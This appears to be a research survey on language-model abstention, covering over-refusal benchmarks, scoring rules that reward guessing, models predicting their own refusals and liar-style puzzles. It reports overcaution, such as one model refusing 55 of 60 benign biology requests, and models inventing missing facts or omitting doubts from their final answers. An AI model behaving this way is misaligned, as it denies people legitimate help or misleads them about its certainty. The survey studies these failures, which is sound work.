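Users usually see only the wording of an answer, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. If users were shown one right and one wrong answer, and assumed the more hedged one was wrong, they would be correct about 56% of the time, guessing at random when the two were equally hedged.

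### When the target is rare

Suppose, for illustration, that a million questions include 100 unanswerable ones, and that a screen catches 99% of these but also refuses 1% of the harmless questions. It would catch 99 unanswerable questions and refuse 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in a hundred would be justified. For half of its refusals to be justified, it could refuse only about one harmless question in 10,000.

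Tests of abstention can hide this problem because so many of their questions should be refused. In one sample in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), 44.7% of the 8,220 questions have no definite answer. The same screen would catch about 3,641 of those and wrongly refuse about 45 others, so nearly 99% of its refusals would be correct.

### Questions without an answer

That sample comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which collects more than 35,000 questions in 20 sets and tests 20 models on them. The questions without a definite answer fall into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, necessary facts are missing, or the user's intention is unclear. An example of missing facts is a question that asks for a dog's dose of a drug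 at "5mg/kg" without giving the dog's weight. None of the six groups is about self-reference.

Models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with unknown answers, and almost never on a set of medical ones. Llama models with 405 billion parameters did barely better than those with 8 billion. A language model graded the responses, and its grades matched those of human graders on 88% of a sample.

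Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from. Abstention on questions that called for it fell by 24% on average, even though s1.1, for instance, got more of the answerable questions right. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on some questions, and the model often invented the missing facts.

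The reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally detect whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain when it isn't. An instruction listing situations that call for abstention helped, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a benefit from changing the training reward.

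Reasoning does not always reduce abstention. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so a model only has to detect that it lacks the answer, which may be a different skill from detecting that a question is defective.

More recent models still have trouble with this. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question had four answers and an option to abstain, and came in two versions. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one, so the model should have abstained. Each model answered both versions three times. The error rates below are approximate and derived from the published figures.

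| Model | Coverage when the right answer was offered | Error rate among those answers | Rise in abstention when it was removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 37.0% | 8% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.5% | 41% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.7% | 32% | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.9% | 30% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.6% | 41% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 40% | 2.6 |
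| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 99.8% | 42% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 48% | 1.5 |

Declining more questions did not always make a model more accurate on those it answered. Claude Sonnet 5 declined almost half the questions and got about 41% of the rest wrong, the same rate as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which declined only 6%. ChatGPT Astra declined more than Claude Sonnet 5 but was right on about 92% of the questions it answered.

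A model that could reliably identify the right answers would almost never abstain when they were available and almost always abstain when they were removed, but no model came close to this. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Part of the reason is that a model that can't identify the right answer can't detect that it is missing. But ChatGPT 5.6 Terra chose the right answer about half the time when it was available, twice the rate expected from guessing, and abstained only 1.5% of the time when it was removed.

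Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as a mistake, which is harsh when a model abstains on a question it can't answer correctly. Language models also generated and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is easier to see when a model refuses for safety reasons, because the tester can use plainly harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on prompts about biological research, including 12 benign prompts that each model received five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of those 60 requests (91.7%). Across all the prompts, including borderline ones, the refusal rate was 97.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, 80.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.6% for both Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro, and zero for DeepSeek R1.

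Some models' refusal rates depended heavily on how the prompts were framed. Amazon Nova Pro's rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under one alternative framing, so a refusal rate measured under a single framing is a poor guide to how a model will treat the same request worded differently.

However, a high refusal rate is not always a fault. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined how often models make up software packages. Refusal rates ranged from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini. Some of those refusals may have been mistakes, but refusing is better than recommending a nonexistent package.

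### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess scores better on average than an abstention. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will therefore get models that guess. For example, o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini when only right answers are counted, even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong ones.

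The argument assumes that some answer would earn the point. For "Will you answer no to this question?", answering yes, answering no and abstaining all earn nothing, so the usual scoring gives a model no reason to prefer one over the others.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, t, in the question. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability q of being right, its average score is

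q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when q exceeds t, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly give 2) and 9 points for 0.9. With any such penalty, abstaining also becomes the best reply to "Will you answer no to this question?" Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to adopt this scoring, because a few extra tests for invented facts would not change what developers aim for. They published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

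Later experiments suggest that stating the penalty is not enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence hardly changed as penalties rose, and remained a useful guide to which answers were right. But the models failed to abstain when their confidence was too low to justify an answer, so they scored worse than they could have. Training models to follow the rule is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) accepts the scoring rule as a training reward, but describes earlier failed attempts to make one model follow any confidence target the user chose.

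Even counting abstentions is difficult. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests how open models respond to stated scoring rules, uses several graders, one of which looks for phrases such as "not sure" or "unknown" in the first sentence of a reply. Like a screen for forbidden words, this grader can make mistakes, since an answer naming the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier would count as an abstention. The study also counts a reply as an abstention if the model runs out of space while still reasoning, although such a reply neither answers the question nor declines to.

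### Models that predict their own refusals

These results concern abstention in general. A few experiments come closer to self-reference by asking a model whether it will refuse a request, then giving it the request in a new conversation. The model can't see its earlier prediction, so the question is harmless, like the word-prediction task in *Me, Myself, and π*.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) used 300 requests ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted whether it would refuse 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. On requests that a model refused only 20–40% of the time, accuracy fell to between 55.6% and 77.8%.

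A model may not need to know much about itself to predict its own refusals well. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of borderline requests and 57% of "likely harmful" ones, the second-highest of five harm levels. If models always answered requests at the two safest levels and always refused those at the highest, then predicting a refusal for the two most harmful levels and an answer for the rest would be right about 93% of the time.

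The predictions show the same trade-off between accuracy and coverage as ordinary answers. Keeping only Sonnet 4.5's most confident predictions raised its accuracy to 98.3% and reduced coverage to 85.4%. The same filter lowered Llama's accuracy to 76.3%, because its confidence was a poor indicator of whether its predictions were correct.

An earlier study had much less favourable results. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked 15 models whether they would answer each of about 1,000 questions. o4-mini predicted most accurately, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Most models erred mainly by answering questions they had predicted they would not answer. The two studies are hard to compare because in the earlier one each model judged whether its own reply counted as an answer, and predictions in the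 wrong format counted as errors.

Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote questions they could answer easily. One Llama model asked for the capital of France. The task rules out "Will you answer no to this question?", because the model can't supply the correct answer before replying to the question.

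Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, provide evidence that models asked about their own behaviour mostly predict how AI assistants behave in general. They asked models how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or lie under pressure. The models' answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead did just as well, at 0.28.

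Training can improve self-prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from *Looking Inward* (2024) in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that behaviour. *Looking Inward* found no such advantage when the question was whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway the model's answer. A Llama model trained to predict this about itself was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o trained to predict the Llama model was right 76.5% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record also changed the behaviour it was learning to predict.

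### Liar puzzles

Language models often label statements paradoxical when they are only circular. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) gives an example with three speakers. A says B's statement is true, B says C's is false, and C says B's is true but A's is false. Kripke's method, which assigns truth values in stages, cannot assign any here because each statement's value depends on another's. But checking all eight combinations of true and false shows that exactly one is consistent, with A and B true and C false.

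Bae built 56 puzzles of this kind, with four to six statements each and exactly one solution. Each puzzle had a twin with the same solution, in which fixed truth values replaced the references that closed the loops. Four open models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, answered 32% of the circular puzzles correctly and 72% of the twins. They wrongly reported a contradiction 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular puzzles than for the twins.

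These models would make poor screens. In the full collection, they reported a contradiction for 64% of the circular puzzles that had no solution, but also for 43% of those that had at least one. A screen that relied on their answers would miss about a third of the paradoxes and refuse more than two fifths of the solvable puzzles.

Rewriting the 56 puzzles as logical formulas, without any mention of truth, reduced false reports of contradiction by 36.4 percentage points. But accuracy fell to 18%, and the models recognised only 16% of the real contradictions. Bae suggests giving the formulas to a separate solving program instead of filtering out the puzzles. This is easy at this scale, since six statements have only 64 combinations of truth values.

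One of Bae's checks also matters for the programs that trap a system by running a copy of it. Bae had the models choose the most probable word at every step, which should have made their replies repeatable. But when Bae gave each of the four models 64 of the prompts again, one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 of the 256 verdicts stayed the same, because small rounding differences can change a long chain of reasoning. An exact copy of such a model may therefore reply differently unless it runs under the same conditions as the original.

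Bae's puzzles are about statements that refer to other statements, and the refusal experiments are about a model's reply to a separate request. There appear to be no tests that ask a model about its reply to the question it is answering. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (Balani and Panda, 2026) uses "self-referential" in a different sense, for prompts that lead a model to describe its own experience. Across 360 replies from a Gemini model, answers to these prompts varied more than answers to philosophical or factual questions, but this doesn't show how the model would handle "Will you answer no to this question?"

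A direct test would not need experts to prepare the correct answers, because those answers follow from the model's replies. The main difficulty in grading would be deciding whether a long discussion of the liar paradox counts as an abstention.
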